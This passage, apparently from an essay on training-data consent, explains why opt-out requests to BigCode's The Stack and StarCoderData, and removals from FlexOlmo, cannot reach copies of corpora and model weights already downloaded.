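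In practice, a request takes effect only when the developer next trains a model on an up-to-date corpus. Suppose the date library's author sent BigCode her request in March 2023. She would be too late for StarCoder but in time for the second version of The Stack. However, BigCode also released StarCoderData, the cleaned corpus behind StarCoder, which reflects removal requests only up to 9 February 2023. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on StarCoderData, so its developers could have trained on her library three years after she objected. Apertus was also trained on StarCoderData.

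BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months and required people who downloaded it to agree to switch to the newest version. By May 2023 people had downloaded the corpus 50,200 times, so BigCode could hardly check what happened to every copy. It is unclear whether the duty to update also covers StarCoderData.

Model weights spread in the same way. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, fine-tune it and publish the result under a new name. Even a developer that retrained its model without the date library could only offer the new version and hope that people switched. They would have little reason to switch if the old version worked just as well.

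FlexOlmo makes deletion easy, but it has the same weakness once the weights are public. If a newspaper withdraws, the researchers can publish a version without its modules, but people who downloaded the earlier version will still have them. The newspaper could avoid this by keeping its modules on its own servers and letting approved users connect to them. Then it could withdraw at any time, but that part of the model would no longer be open-weight.
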